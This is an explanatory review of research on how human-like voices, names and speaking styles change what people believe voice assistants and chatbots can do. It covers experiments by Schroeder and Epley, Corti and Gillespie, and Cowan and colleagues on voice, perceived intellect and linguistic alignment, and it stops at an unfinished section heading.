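# How human-like voices and names affect what people think a voice assistant can do

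## What overestimating a talking machine means and how it is measured

A voice assistant is a program that people speak to and that answers aloud, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or the voice mode of a chatbot. Most users don't know how one works, so they judge its abilities from how it sounds, what its maker calls it, how it phrases its answers and how it has performed so far. Since the early 1990s, psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction have studied how human-like features affect these judgements and whether such features lead people to expect more than a machine can do.

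Suppose a family has a kitchen speaker that sets timers, reads out the weather and keeps a calendar. The manufacturer replaces its flat voice with one that rises and falls like a person's, but the software still recognises the same words and fails at the same requests. Someone who hears "I've moved the dentist to Thursday" in the new voice may think the assistant is cleverer, and may then ask it to rearrange a whole week around a school holiday without checking the result. The new voice has contributed to a mistake if the assistant can't do this, but if it can, the family has found a useful function they might not have tried with the flat voice.

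### Cues and what people infer from them

A voice cue is a property of how a system sounds apart from the words it says, such as accent, speed or intonation (the rise and fall of pitch). A naming cue is a name, title or label that someone gives a system, such as "Sam", "Assistant" or "Chatbot". Conversational style is the way a system phrases what it says, including whether it uses full sentences, whether it says "I", and whether it refers to "that trip" or repeats the destination and date. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing human-like language models, counts names among the cues that form a first impression. It warns that such cues backfire when they suggest more depth or social intelligence than the system can reliably deliver.

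Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, above all a mind that thinks and feels, to something that is not human. It is a person's interpretation, whereas cues are features of the machine. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, complain that research on robots often uses one word for both, which makes it hard to tell whether a design feature or the user's interpretation of it produced an effect. They imagine a robot that has eyes and moves away when someone approaches. One onlooker may conclude that the robot is frightened, and another that it is politely making room. A third, who knows how engineers build such robots, may recognise the eyes as a feature meant to put people at ease.

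Perceived capability is what a user believes a system can do, whether or not it can. It can occur without anthropomorphism, and the reverse is also true. People expect a pocket calculator to do arithmetic perfectly without thinking it has a mind, while a child may believe that a toy dog has feelings but not expect it to do any work. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel* (2026), a study of an AI assistant built into an online platform, distinguishes the range of abilities that an interface makes visible from the range that users attribute to the system. A voice displays hardly any ability except speaking, so listeners have to infer whether the assistant can manage a calendar or do arithmetic.

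### Five outcomes that studies run together

Experimenters who change a cue have measured its effect on at least five different things. Perceived intelligence is how clever someone thinks the system is in general. Perceived communicative ability is how well they think it understands and makes itself understood. Trust is a readiness to depend on the system when something is at stake, and liking is finding it pleasant. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's answer or handing it the task.

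Only intelligence and communicative ability are beliefs about capability. The other three may follow from such beliefs, but they also have other causes. Reliance, for example, can change while the user's opinion of the machine stays the same. A driver may rely on a poor navigation system because there is no map in the car. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), which examines how expectations affect people's ratings of language models, cites earlier work in which people who overestimated their own competence relied on a system less appropriately.

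Some questionnaires measure these outcomes separately. The Godspeed series, which Phillips and de Visser list among the standard instruments for judging robots, has one scale for likeability and another for perceived intelligence. Other questionnaires combine the outcomes, as in a well-known 1994 experiment that Heyselaar (2023) repeated in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (CASA stands for "computers are social actors", a theory explained below). The original procedure called for combining 21 ratings into a single score, including "competent" and "knowledgeable" as well as "fun", "warm" and "likable". If a friendlier voice raised such a score, the score alone would not show whether people thought the machine was more able or only enjoyed it more.

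### Inflation as a difference between two rates

Overestimation, or inflated perceived capability, is perceived capability that exceeds actual capability. Its simplest measure is a subtraction:

inflation = believed success rate − actual success rate

A positive result means that users overestimate the system, and a negative result means that they underestimate it. Both rates have to refer to the same kind of request.

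A hypothetical assistant succeeds on 5 of 10 requests. People who hear it in a robotic voice expect 6 successes, and people who hear it in a human voice expect 8. The robotic-voice group overestimates the assistant by 10 percentage points and the human-voice group by 30, so the human voice adds 20 points of error. If the manufacturer then improves the software until it succeeds on 9 of 10 requests, and expectations stay the same, the robotic-voice group underestimates the assistant by 30 points and the human-voice group by only 10. The human voice still raises expectations by 20 points, but it now makes them more accurate.

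| Actual successes out of 10 | Inflation with the robotic voice (users expect 6) | Inflation with the human voice (users expect 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | +10 points | +30 points |
| 7 | −10 points | +10 points |
| 9 | −30 points | −10 points |

The human voice makes people's estimates less accurate when the assistant's actual capability is below 7 of 10, the midpoint between the two expectations, and more accurate when it is above. A study that reports only the 20-point difference between the voices shows that voice affects perceived capability, but not which row of the table its participants were in.

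For written answers, researchers have measured expected and actual accuracy in the same unit. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a language model's answer and explanation, and asked them for the probability that the answer was right. The models had correctly answered 55% of one set of 350 multiple-choice questions, 50% of another, and 63% of 336 trivia questions. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated this accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. The models are long out of date, but an experimenter could still use the method, varying the voice instead of the length.

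They also tracked how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, which the subtraction does not measure. If a system is right 70% of the time, someone who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right shows no inflation but still cannot tell which answers to check.

Most studies of voices collect ratings instead of probabilities, so overestimation can't be measured by subtracting a system's actual success rate from the rating. Jacobs and Kiesler (2025), in *GenAI Voice Mode in Programming Education*, gave ninth-graders at a German school a talking tutor for their Python exercises, and judged 71.4% of its 416 pieces of feedback correct. The nine pupils who used it rated its competence and dependability at 5.65 on a seven-point scale. This rating doesn't establish that they overestimated the tutor, although Jacobs and Kiesler point out that novices may not notice wrong advice. Dividing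 5.65 by 7 gives 81%, while counting from the bottom of the scale, which is 1, gives 78%, and no pupil expressed either belief. A pupil may have meant "competent for a machine". There was also no single success rate to compare with the rating, because the tutor was right in all 16 of its comments about what a task required but wrong in 16 of the 22 cases where it tried to supply the correct result.

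### Three tests for every case

An experiment has to pass three tests before it can show that a human-like cue makes people overestimate a machine.

To measure the effect of a cue, researchers need to change only that cue, which is hard to do. A recording of a person usually differs from a synthetic voice in pace and clarity as well as in how human it sounds, and listeners may credit a speaker with more ability just because they caught more of the words. If an assistant gets a name, a face and a chattier script all at once, researchers can't tell which of them caused any effect. Comparisons between products on sale are even less reliable, since the better-sounding product may also run better software.

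A study of overestimation needs to measure what people believe the system can do. A score for trust or liking is not enough, for the reasons already given. Timing also matters, because a rating given before people use a system records what they expect, while a later one mixes expectation with experience. *Talking to...uh...um...Machines* (2025), a study of speech agents that hesitate as people do, handled this by giving participants the same questionnaire before they met their partner and again after the task.

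To measure overestimation, a study must compare what people believe a system can do with its success rate on the same tasks. When an experimenter plays the same scripted replies to everyone, there may be no such rate. The study can then report at most that people thought more highly of one version, not whether they thought too highly of it. Jacobs and Kiesler's careful study of a tutor made part of this comparison. Pupils rated competence and the researchers checked the answers, but the rating and the check were in different units. All the pupils also heard the same voice, so the study could not measure the voice's effect.

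### Partner models and the questionnaire that measures them

Much of the research on speech describes users' beliefs as a partner model, which is a speaker's set of beliefs about how well a dialogue partner can communicate. The idea comes from the study of conversation between people, who speak differently to a toddler, a foreigner and a colleague. It is narrower than a mental model, which is a person's internal picture of how something works. *What Do We See in Them* (Doyle, Clark and Cowan, 2021) describes a speaker as starting with a global model, a stereotype that accent, age, gender or choice of words can trigger, which experience gradually turns into a local model of the particular partner. A human-sounding voice would affect the global model, at the start of this process.

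For years researchers inferred partner models from the way people talked. Speakers tend to reuse a partner's words, a habit known as linguistic alignment. In some experiments they did so more with a computer than with a person, and more with a computer they believed to be basic than with one they believed to be advanced. Researchers usually interpret this as people trying to help a partner they consider weak. Other similar experiments found no difference, which is hard to interpret because people's beliefs may have stayed the same or may have changed without affecting their word choice.

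That difficulty led to a direct measure, the Partner Modelling Questionnaire. In 2021 Doyle and colleagues had 21 people ask Siri, Alexa and a member of the research team the same nine questions, then write down pairs of opposite words to describe how the three differed as partners. This produced 246 distinct pairs. The team added more from existing questionnaires, cut the pool to 51, and recruited 390 users of speech systems to rate the assistant they used most. They kept the answers of 356 users, which fell into three clusters, or factors.

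Doyle, Gessinger and colleagues (2023), in *The Partner Modelling Questionnaire*, then cut the list to 18 pairs. Each pair forms the two ends of a seven-point scale:

- competence and dependability, with nine pairs, such as competent/incompetent, reliable/uncertain and precise/vague
- human-likeness, with six pairs, such as human-like/machine-like, warm/cold and social/transactional
- communicative flexibility, with three pairs, such as flexible/inflexible and interpretive/literal

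Doyle and colleagues tested the structure of the Partner Modeling Questionnaire on 117 people and then on a new sample of 254, of whom they analysed 232. The 18-pair version fitted the answers better than a longer one of 23 pairs, though it narrowly missed the usual cut-offs on two standard measures of fit. When 106 people filled it in three times over 16 weeks, their total scores agreed well (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). The flexibility part is weak. Its three pairs had an internal consistency of only 0.47 in the sample of 232, compared with 0.88 for competence (the maximum is 1). The entry *Partner Modeling Questionnaire (PMQ)* in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of instruments for research on people and robots, gives the questionnaire 69% on a checklist of good practice. The questionnaire lost marks partly for having too few respondents at the outset for the number of items,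 and partly for an unclear list of the final 18 pairs, although Doyle and colleagues do print one.

The distinction between human-likeness and competence matters most here. The two scores barely rise and fall together, so people don't simply think better of whatever seems more human. In the original sample the correlation between the scores was 0.22, which means they shared about 5% of their variation. In the sample of 117, people's opinion of how accurately their assistant responded correlated strongly with the competence score (0.76) but only weakly with the human-likeness score (0.26). The German pupils also separated the two, rating their tutor's human-likeness at 3.41 and its competence at 5.65.

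These correlations come from different people describing assistants they already knew, so they do not rule out that a new voice could raise competence ratings. Only an experiment that changes the voice and collects both scores can settle that. The correlations do mean that a high human-likeness score is not evidence of high perceived capability. The "accuracy" in the comparison was also an opinion, because the questionnaire measures what people believe about a partner, mainly as a communicator, and not whether they are right. Nearly all the respondents had Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant in mind, and people may rate the flexibility of today's voice models differently.

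### Two explanations

One account of why a voice changes people's opinion of a program is that they respond to it socially and automatically, without needing to believe that the computer is human. In *Computers Are Social Actors*, a talk at Stanford University, Nass (1992) reported that people with plenty of computer experience applied social rules when they judged a computer's performance. For instance, they gave more weight to praise from others than to self-praise. The conference paper *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* added that minimal cues were enough to produce this effect, and that people treated different voices as distinct agents. The proposed explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of human history only people behaved in richly social ways, so listeners respond socially to a social cue before they consider what is producing it.

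Later evidence is less consistent. In the 1994 experiment that Heyselaar repeated, with ten people in each group, people rated a computer tutor higher when they answered on the same machine (5.6 out of 10) than on an identical one next door (4.5), as if they were being polite to it. With 132 people, Heyselaar found a rating of 5.7 in both groups, and suggests that social responses fade once a technology is no longer new. Today's participants may also have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both. Neither experiment used sound, so the failed replication does not show whether people still respond socially to voices. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that people will respond socially to chatbots because chatbots are still new, but this prediction is not yet supported by evidence.

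If the automatic account is right, it also makes overestimation harder to measure. A person who is polite to a machine may rate it as more competent without expecting it to perform any better. Asking how many of the next ten requests will succeed is safer, because courtesy is less likely to affect the answer.

In the other account, people react this way because they reason from what they know about humans. They know themselves and other people far better than they know software, so they begin with that knowledge and adjust it. The review *Anthropomorphizing Technology* traces this idea to a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues, who add two motives, a wish for company and a wish to cope effectively with one's surroundings. Doyle and colleagues (2021) describe a study of landmarks in which people's estimates of what a machine would know closely followed their estimates of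 what other people would know, although they expected the machine to know more. People who speak fluently usually have common sense and remember what was said a minute ago, so a listener who reasons from humans will expect the same of a fluent machine. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which people overestimated AI agents relative to themselves and kept regarding them as a single intelligence even after seeing evidence to the contrary.

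The accounts differ over how experience should change people's responses. An automatic response should persist even in people who know they are talking to software, whereas an inference should weaken as they learn what the software gets wrong. Doyle and colleagues argue that human-like design sets high expectations, which users soon lower when they notice the mismatch with what the assistant can do. If so, a voice will have a larger effect in an experiment lasting a few minutes than on a family that has lived with it for a year.

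## A human voice reading computer-generated text

Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, tested whether hearing a person read a computer's text aloud makes people mistake the machine for a person. They also tested whether removing the voice makes people mistake a person for a machine. In each of their four experiments, observers judged whether a human or a computer had created a script, and the speaker was always human.

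### Nonsense from the Postmodernism Generator

Experiment 2 comes closest to a voice assistant because a computer produced the words. Schroeder and Epley took text from the Postmodernism Generator, a program that assembles grammatical but meaningless academic prose, and had ten people read it aloud. Each of the 243 observers either read the text, heard a recording of it, watched a video with sound, or watched a video with subtitles instead of the voice.

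The voice nearly doubled the share of people who wrongly thought a human had written the computer-generated text, from 32.3% of those who read it to 60.0% of those who heard it. People who watched the subtitled video were no more likely to make this mistake than those who read the plain text. This counts against the idea that people assume a human author whenever they see a person performing the script.

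The result for video with sound is harder to explain. Viewers saw and heard the same ten people that the listeners heard, but only 40.0% of viewers thought the author was human. If a voice reveals a mind, adding a face should not reduce the share of people who believe the author is human by a third. One possible reason is that people who read aloud something they don't understand look as if they are reading, which may make viewers doubt that there is real thought behind the words, but Experiment 2 did not test this.

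Chance is another possible reason. If the observers split evenly among the four forms, each percentage comes from about 60 people, and a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 17 or 18 points. The true gap between sound alone and sound with video could then be anywhere from 2 to 38 points. By the same calculation, sound alone clearly raised the figure above that for text, but sound with video did not clearly do so. The margin also does not account for variation among the ten speakers who made all the recordings, a few of whom may have been unusually convincing or wooden.

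In Experiments 1 and 3, people had composed the words themselves, so "human" was the correct answer. Again, hearing the words made observers more likely to give that answer. The table also includes Experiment 4, which compared two styles of reading.

| Experiment | Thought the author was human after hearing the script | After reading it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.8% | 53.6% | 27.2 points |
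| 2 | 60.0% | 32.3% | 27.7 points |
| 3 (readers saw transcripts) | 79.1% | 55.9% | 23.2 points |
| 4, lively voice | 65.0% | 47.2% | 17.8 points |
| 4, flat voice | 50.3% | 47.2% | 3.1 points |

The voice therefore made observers more accurate about human authors and less accurate about the machine. If half of a set of scripts came from people, as in Experiment 1, and half from the generator, listeners would be right about 80.8% of the human scripts and 40.0% of the computer's, an average of 60.4%. Readers would be right about 53.6% and 67.7%, an average of 60.7%. These figures suggest that the voice made people more likely to answer "human" whoever the author was, but did not help them tell the two apart. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different scripts and observers.

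### Intonation as a cue to a thinking mind

Epley's explanation is that people cannot see another person's thinking but can hear it. In an essay for Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, he describes tone, volume and pace as "honest signals" of thinking and feeling. A rise in pitch may convey enthusiasm, and a pause may suggest that the speaker is working something out. These paralinguistic cues, the features of speech other than words, reflect what speakers think and feel when they voice their own thoughts, but someone who reads a machine's text aloud adds them to words that no human thinking produced.

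If this explanation is right, a human voice without such variation should have little effect. Experiment 4 tested this by having observers hear a script in a lively voice, hear it in a flat voice, or read it. Of those who heard the lively voice, 65.0% thought the author was human. For the flat voice the figure was 50.3%, only slightly more than the 47.2% for the text.

Schroeder and Epley also measured intonation as the standard deviation of pitch, which is larger when a voice rises and falls more. It was 38.8 hertz (vibrations per second) in the lively readings and 23.7 in the flat ones. They then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In its simplest form, the analysis divides an effect into two parts:

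total effect = direct effect + (a × b)

Here *a* is the difference in pitch variation between the lively and flat readings, and *b* is the change in observers' judgements associated with each extra hertz of variation when reading style is held constant. The direct effect is the part of the style's effect that doesn't come through pitch variation. The equation is exact for straight-line models and approximate for yes-or-no judgements like these. From the figures above, *a* is 15.1 hertz and the total effect is 14.7 percentage points, so each extra hertz would have to add just under one point for pitch variation to account for the whole effect. Schroeder and Epley found that pitch variation did statistically account for the difference between the two styles.

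This result fits the idea that intonation conveys a mind, but cannot prove it. The experimenters controlled the style of reading, so they can say that style changed people's judgements, but they did not control pitch separately. Lively readers also tend to vary their pace, pauses and emphasis. If pauses convinced listeners, and the readers who paused more also varied their pitch more, pitch would wrongly appear to be the cause in the analysis.

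A later experiment shows how serious this problem is. In *The Humanizing Voice*, Schroeder, Kardas and Epley (2017) compared recordings of eight people explaining their political choices with recordings of text-to-speech software reading the same words aloud. Across the recordings, average pitch, pitch variation and pauses rose and fell almost together, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement). The researchers therefore had to analyze each cue separately, and they concluded that intonation and pauses were the most likely causes of the effect.

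The evidence that pauses explain the human voices' advantage is weaker than the evidence for intonation. With no cues in the analysis, human voices had an estimated advantage of 0.33 in ratings of how humanlike the speakers were. Adding intonation reduced this to 0.23, which was no longer statistically significant. Adding pauses also made the advantage non-significant, but only because the estimate became more uncertain. The estimate rose slightly, to 0.36, so this result does not show that pauses explained any of the advantage.

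A more direct test would use software to flatten the pitch of a single lively recording, leaving the words, timing and loudness unchanged. If listeners then stopped thinking a human wrote the text, intonation would be the cause.

### Job candidates who seemed cleverer when heard

The 2016 experiments show that a voice can make people think a person wrote a text, but not that it makes them expect better work from the writer. Someone may decide that a person wrote a page of postmodern nonsense and still think poorly of the writer's intellect.

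Schroeder and Epley (2015) did ask about competence in *The Sound of Intellect*, but they studied judgments of people rather than computers. They filmed 18 MBA students giving a short pitch to the employer they would most like to work for. Then 162 visitors to a Chicago science museum each watched, heard or read one pitch. The visitors rated how competent, thoughtful and intelligent the candidate seemed compared with an average applicant for an MBA-level job, from −5 (much less) to 5 (much more). The researchers averaged the three ratings into a score for intellect.

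Listeners gave the candidates an average rating of 0.91, while people who read transcripts of the same pitches gave them −0.70. Adding video made no reliable difference (1.09), unlike in the experiment with the Postmodernism Generator. Seeing these candidates may not have lowered their ratings because they were speaking for themselves. Listeners were also more willing to hire them, averaging 4.34 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 3.06 for readers.

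The transcripts might have hurt the candidates because transcribed speech can look clumsy, even though the researchers removed most of the "ums". In a second experiment, some of the 218 evaluators read letters that the same students had written for their employers. The letters did no better than the transcripts. They scored 0.31 for intellect, compared with 0.35 for the transcripts and 1.12 for the spoken pitches.

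In the third experiment, as in the one with the generator, the speakers had not composed the words. Four actors read the students' letters aloud as if making up the lines on the spot. Evaluators rated the candidates' intellect at 2.36 on average when they heard the two women, 2.33 when they heard the two men, and 1.37 when they read the letters. A version with 18 untrained readers produced a similar gap. The actors' voices raised ratings of intellect but did not reliably raise general impressions of the candidates, which included how much evaluators liked them. Warmer feelings towards the speaker are therefore unlikely to fully explain the higher intellect ratings, although both scores rose in the other experiments.

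The effect also appeared among people with hiring experience. Schroeder and Epley sent pitches to professional recruiters who hired from this same business school, and 39 took part. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who listened rated the candidates' intellect at 5.63, while those who read transcripts rated it at 3.65. The gap is large, but its size is uncertain because the study used few recruiters and only three pitches.

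Speakers don't seem to expect these effects. The MBA students predicted that their spoken and written pitches would be received about equally well, and 40 job seekers from the general public thought writing would serve them better. Epley's essay reports a survey in which about a thousand people imagined making a pitch and wanting to seem as intelligent as possible, and 70% said they would write it. People who don't know that a voice affects such judgements have little reason to correct for it when they listen.

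Nobody tested how able the candidates were, so we can't tell from the ratings whether listeners overrated them or readers underrated them. Schroeder and Epley favour the second interpretation, that text makes a real mind harder to notice. But if a machine's voice suggested reasoning the machine could not do, the readers' lower ratings would be more accurate.

### From human readers to synthetic voices

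Human voices read the 2016 scripts and the job pitches, whereas a voice assistant speaks through text-to-speech. The 2017 experiment with political speeches included synthetic voices, with software reading the eight speeches in stock voices called "Alice" and "George". Schroeder and colleagues told listeners to these versions that they had "asked someone to read it aloud", so the experiment tested how the voices sounded, not what people think of software.

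The 632 people in the final sample rated the speakers on traits related to thinking, such as being rational and logical, and on traits related to warmth and emotional responsiveness. Both scales ran from −3 to 3, with 0 for the average person. Participants who disagreed with a speaker's politics rated the speaker 0.66 on the thinking traits when they heard the speaker's own voice and 0.28 when they read a transcript. Ratings for the synthetic voice fell between these and did not differ reliably from either. On the warmth traits, the synthetic voice scored lower than both the speaker's own voice and the transcript.

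These ratings only partly support the intonation account, which predicts that a flat voice mainly lowers how much listeners credit a speaker with thinking. The synthetic voices were flat, with pitch that varied by 23.3 hertz, almost exactly as much as in the flat human readings in the 2016 study, compared with 51.0 hertz for the speakers' own voices. But they also took a third longer to deliver the speeches, so flatness was not the only difference. A synthetic voice with human intonation might have been rated closer to the real speakers, but this experiment did not include one.

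When listeners shared a speaker's politics, neither the human nor the synthetic voice had a reliable effect on the thinking traits. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that people assume those who agree with them think as they do, and so rely less on other cues. Results among people who agreed were inconsistent across the team's four experiments. Voice may therefore matter most when listeners already doubt the speaker's ability to think. Many people have such doubts about machines, but the speakers in these experiments were all political supporters or people with strong opinions, so applying this idea to software is a guess.

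Sound quality can also affect these judgements, apart from intonation. *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl, 2025) examines the distortion that technology such as videoconferencing adds to a voice. According to Scientific American, a human or computerised voice in the study's recordings read one of three scripts, as a job applicant, a possible romantic partner or someone describing a car accident. Poor sound quality lowered people's impressions of the speaker, including of the speaker's intelligence.

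Distortion of this kind has nothing to do with a speaker's mind. Listeners may simply have thought less of speakers who were unpleasant or tiring to hear, so an old synthetic voice could score lower than a recording of a person partly because it sounds less clean.

### A chatbot's words in a live conversation

Observers in the experiments with scripts heard a recording once and could not reply, whereas someone talking to an assistant can ask it a question and notice when the answer makes no sense. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) had a woman with a hidden earpiece repeat a chatbot's replies while sitting face to face with a participant. Other participants read the same kind of replies on a screen. The first group could see the speaker as well as hear her, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the voice, but it comes from a different research group and uses real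 exchanges.

In a study by Corti and Gillespie, participants had ten minutes to work out which of two conversation partners was a chatbot and which was a human. Some read the replies as text, and others heard a person speak them. All 21 readers and 18 of the 20 listeners identified the human correctly. But the chatbot seemed more human when a person spoke its words, scoring 4.05 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.14 as text. The hidden human's score did not rise when someone else spoke their words (8.15 spoken, 8.76 as text). The researchers conclude that how words reach people matters less when the conversation is good.

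In a second study, Corti and Gillespie made the conversation less useful for judging whether the words came from a chatbot. They told participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or pretending to be a chatbot, so odd replies fitted both explanations. Of the 30 people who read the replies, 11 believed that a person was pretending, compared with 22 of the 28 who met the speaker. As with the Postmodernism Generator, a human speaker made people more likely to attribute a program's words to a human.

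In a third study, participants expected an ordinary chat with a stranger and heard nothing about chatbots. Afterwards, 14 of the 21 who had read the replies said they felt they had been talking to a computer or robot, compared with 3 of the 20 who had met the speaker. But 15 of those 20 suspected that she was acting or following a script, and when asked what the study was about, some guessed that it concerned shy people or people with a disability such as autism. Those who had met her rated their partner no more human-like than the readers did (2.70 against 2.95).

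They were also less comfortable, at 3.44 out of 10, compared with 5.52 for the people who read the replies. Corti and Gillespie suggest that meeting a person face to face had raised expectations of being understood, which made the chatbot's failures more awkward. Delays may have added to the awkwardness, since replies typically took four to six seconds in the conversations they timed. Like the listeners to the nonsense, most of these participants believed a human had written the words, but they also had evidence from ten minutes of talking about how well their partner could converse.

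## Two computer voices in a picture-matching game

In Corti and Gillespie's experiments, a person spoke the program's words, which isn't possible with a voice assistant. In *Voice anthropomorphism, interlocutor modelling and alignment effects on syntactic choices*, Cowan, Branigan and colleagues (2015) compared two computer voices. They asked one group what they would think of a computer that used each voice, then watched how other people spoke to such a computer during a game.

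### Ratings of the voices

The raters were 63 native English speakers from the universities of Birmingham and Edinburgh. Each listened online to one voice describing eight objects. A third heard a monotone, robotic text-to-speech voice, and a third heard a more human-like one from a system developed at Edinburgh. The rest heard recordings of members of the research team. The researchers told everyone that a computer had generated the voice, so the recordings stood in for a perfect synthesiser.

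Listeners then rated what they would think of a computer system that spoke to them this way, on 15 seven-point scales. The table shows six of these scales, reversed where necessary so that a higher number is always more favourable. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed between the two synthetic voices if the voice made no difference.

| Scale | Robotic voice | Human-like synthetic voice | Recorded person | p, robotic against human-like |
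|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 2.08 | 3.23 | 4.08 | 0.008 |
| Flexible | 2.15 | 3.46 | 4.08 | 0.002 |
| Competent | 3.69 | 4.77 | 5.31 | 0.002 |
| Capable | 4.00 | 4.54 | 5.38 | above 0.05 |
| Trustworthy | 3.62 | 4.31 | 5.31 | above 0.05 |
| Up to date | 1.92 | 3.85 | 5.31 | below 0.001 |

These are trimmed means, which leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings so that a few extreme answers can't distort them. Each mean therefore uses the middle 13 of the 21 listeners' ratings.

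The human-like voice made the computer seem more advanced, flexible and competent. With 15 scales, some differences will look reliable by chance. The results for flexibility and competence would pass a strict correction, which requires p to be below 0.0033 (0.05 divided by 15), but the result for "advanced" would not. Listeners rated the recorded person as more capable than either synthetic voice. Oddly, the two synthetic voices did not differ reliably on "capable", even though it is nearly a synonym of "competent". The human-like one still had the higher average of the two, and 21 listeners per voice may be too few to detect a gap of half a point.

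Ratings of the synthetic voices differed most on the scale from old-fashioned to up to date. Listeners may have reasoned that a flat voice belongs to an old computer and that old computers can do less, without attributing anything like a mind to the newer one. The voices also came from different software, so they may have differed in clarity as well as intonation.

These results don't show that listeners overestimated the computer, because it was imaginary and had no success rate. Listeners who heard the human-like synthetic voice rated it below the midpoint of 4 for both "advanced" and "flexible", so they found it less basic than the robotic one, but hardly impressive.

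### Copying as evidence of belief

A questionnaire only records what people choose to report, so Cowan and colleagues also tested whether a voice changes how people behave. They measured linguistic alignment, people's tendency to reuse words and grammar they have just heard. For example, English speakers can say "give the waitress the apple" or "give the apple to the waitress" with the same meaning. Someone who has just heard one of these forms becomes more likely to use it, even when describing a different event.

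Researchers disagree about why people copy a partner's language. In their review *Linguistic alignment between people and computers*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2010) contrast automatic copying with copying that depends on beliefs about the listener. On the automatic account, hearing a form leaves it active in memory, which makes it easier to produce, whoever the partner is. On the belief account, speakers choose a form because the partner has just used it and so presumably understands it. This matters more when the partner seems less capable, so people should copy a computer more than a person, and a basic computer more than an advanced one. People may also copy to be polite or to be liked, but then they should copy a computer no more than they copy a person.

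Under the belief account, researchers can use copying to measure how capable people think a computer is. Speakers rarely notice that they are copying grammar, so they are unlikely to copy more or less to please a researcher. If a human-like voice makes a computer seem a better communicator, people should copy its grammar less than that of a computer with a robotic voice.

### The game

In Experiment 1, 42 native English speakers at Birmingham each played with one partner: a person, a computer with the robotic voice, or a computer with the human-like synthetic voice. The player saw the partner on entering the room, but a screen across the table then separated them. They took turns describing pictures. The partner described one and the player chose the match from two images, then the player described one for the partner.

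The computer was a Wizard of Oz setup, in which an experimenter listened over Skype and played recorded descriptions by remote control. The human partner also followed a script. In 24 of the 72 rounds, the partner described someone giving, selling or throwing something to someone else, using each grammatical form half the time. The player's next picture showed a similar event with different characters and a different verb, so the player could reuse only the grammar of the partner's description.

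The analysis asks whether copying was stronger with one partner than with another. For a comparison of the robotic computer with the human partner, its core is an equation:

log odds of the "to" form = a + b × P + c × V + d × (P × V)

The log odds are the logarithm of the chance that a player says "the apple to the waitress" divided by the chance of the other form. *P* is 1 if the partner has just used the "to" form and 0 if not, and *V* is 1 for the robotic computer and 0 for the person. The number *b* measures copying with a human partner, *c* measures any general leaning towards the "to" form with the computer, and *d* measures the extra copying with the computer. If the belief account is right, *d* should be above zero and larger for the robotic voice than for the human-like one.

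Players copied their partner's wording, using the "to" form 75% of the time after hearing it and 59% of the time after hearing the alternative (p = 0.002). The table shows the results for each partner. Its gaps differ by a point from a simple subtraction because of rounding.

| Partner | "To" form after hearing it | "To" form after hearing the alternative | Gap (copying) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 72% | 61% | 12 points |
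| Computer, robotic voice | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Computer, human-like voice | 73% | 52% | 20 points |

How much players copied their partner did not differ reliably between the person and either computer. Players copied the human-like computer voice slightly more than the other one, which was the opposite of the prediction.

The experiment could have missed a sizeable effect, though. On the equation's scale, copying with a person (*b*) was 1.39, and the extra copying with the robotic computer (*d*) was 0.30, with a margin of error of about 1.1 either way. True copying with the robotic computer could therefore have been less than half as strong as with a person, or about twice as strong. The published model also compares each computer voice only with the human partner, but a designer choosing between the two voices would most need a direct comparison of them.

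Experiment 2 was designed to make any effect of players' beliefs about their partner easier to detect. People rarely say "the circle that's purple" instead of "the purple circle", so a player who hears the rarer form might notice it and decide to use it for the partner's sake. Cowan and colleagues also widened the difference between the voices by using recordings of a person for the human-like computer. Another 57 people took part, 19 with each partner, and each described 72 coloured shapes among many other pictures.

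Players again copied their partners (p = 0.027), and the type of partner still made no reliable difference. Players used the odd form more often after hearing it, by 1.7 percentage points when it came from a person, 1.9 points from the robotic computer and 3.9 points from the computer with a human voice. But they used it only 88 times in 4,104 descriptions, about one and a half times each, so there was very little behaviour for a voice to affect.

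### Typed games in which beliefs did matter

The prediction came from games in which people typed to an unseen partner. The partner was always the same program, but the experimenters told some players it was a person and others it was a computer. Any difference in how the two groups wrote had to come from what they believed about the partner.

Branigan and colleagues ran one of these games in 2004, using objects with a common name and an acceptable but unusual one, such as "bench" and "seat". Players named the object twice, always choosing the common name, and saw on screen that the partner had picked the right picture. Then the partner called it a "seat". When the object came up again, players switched to "seat" 67% of the time if they thought they were writing to a computer and 15% of the time if they thought they were writing to a person.

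The second group guarded against a weakness the program did not have in this game, since it had understood "bench" twice. By that narrow standard, they underestimated it. A human-like voice might help people with such low expectations judge a machine more accurately by raising those expectations.

A later game in the series comes closer to a change of voice, because every player knew that the partner was a computer and only its presentation differed. While the system appeared to start up, some players saw a screen that said "Basic version", with a 1987 copyright date and an invented magazine review that mentioned its limited features. Others saw "Advanced version: Professional edition", the current year and a review praising its sophisticated technology. The program then behaved identically for both groups and made no mistakes. Players who saw the "advanced" screen still rated the program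 as more competent afterwards, and those who saw the "basic" screen copied its words more. These ratings came from the players themselves, whereas Cowan and colleagues took theirs from people who never played.

The effect seems to occur in speech as well as typing. In *The role of beliefs in lexical alignment*, Branigan, Pickering and colleagues (2011) reported the same pattern from five experiments that included both spoken and typed conversations.

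### Why the voice changed ratings but not grammar

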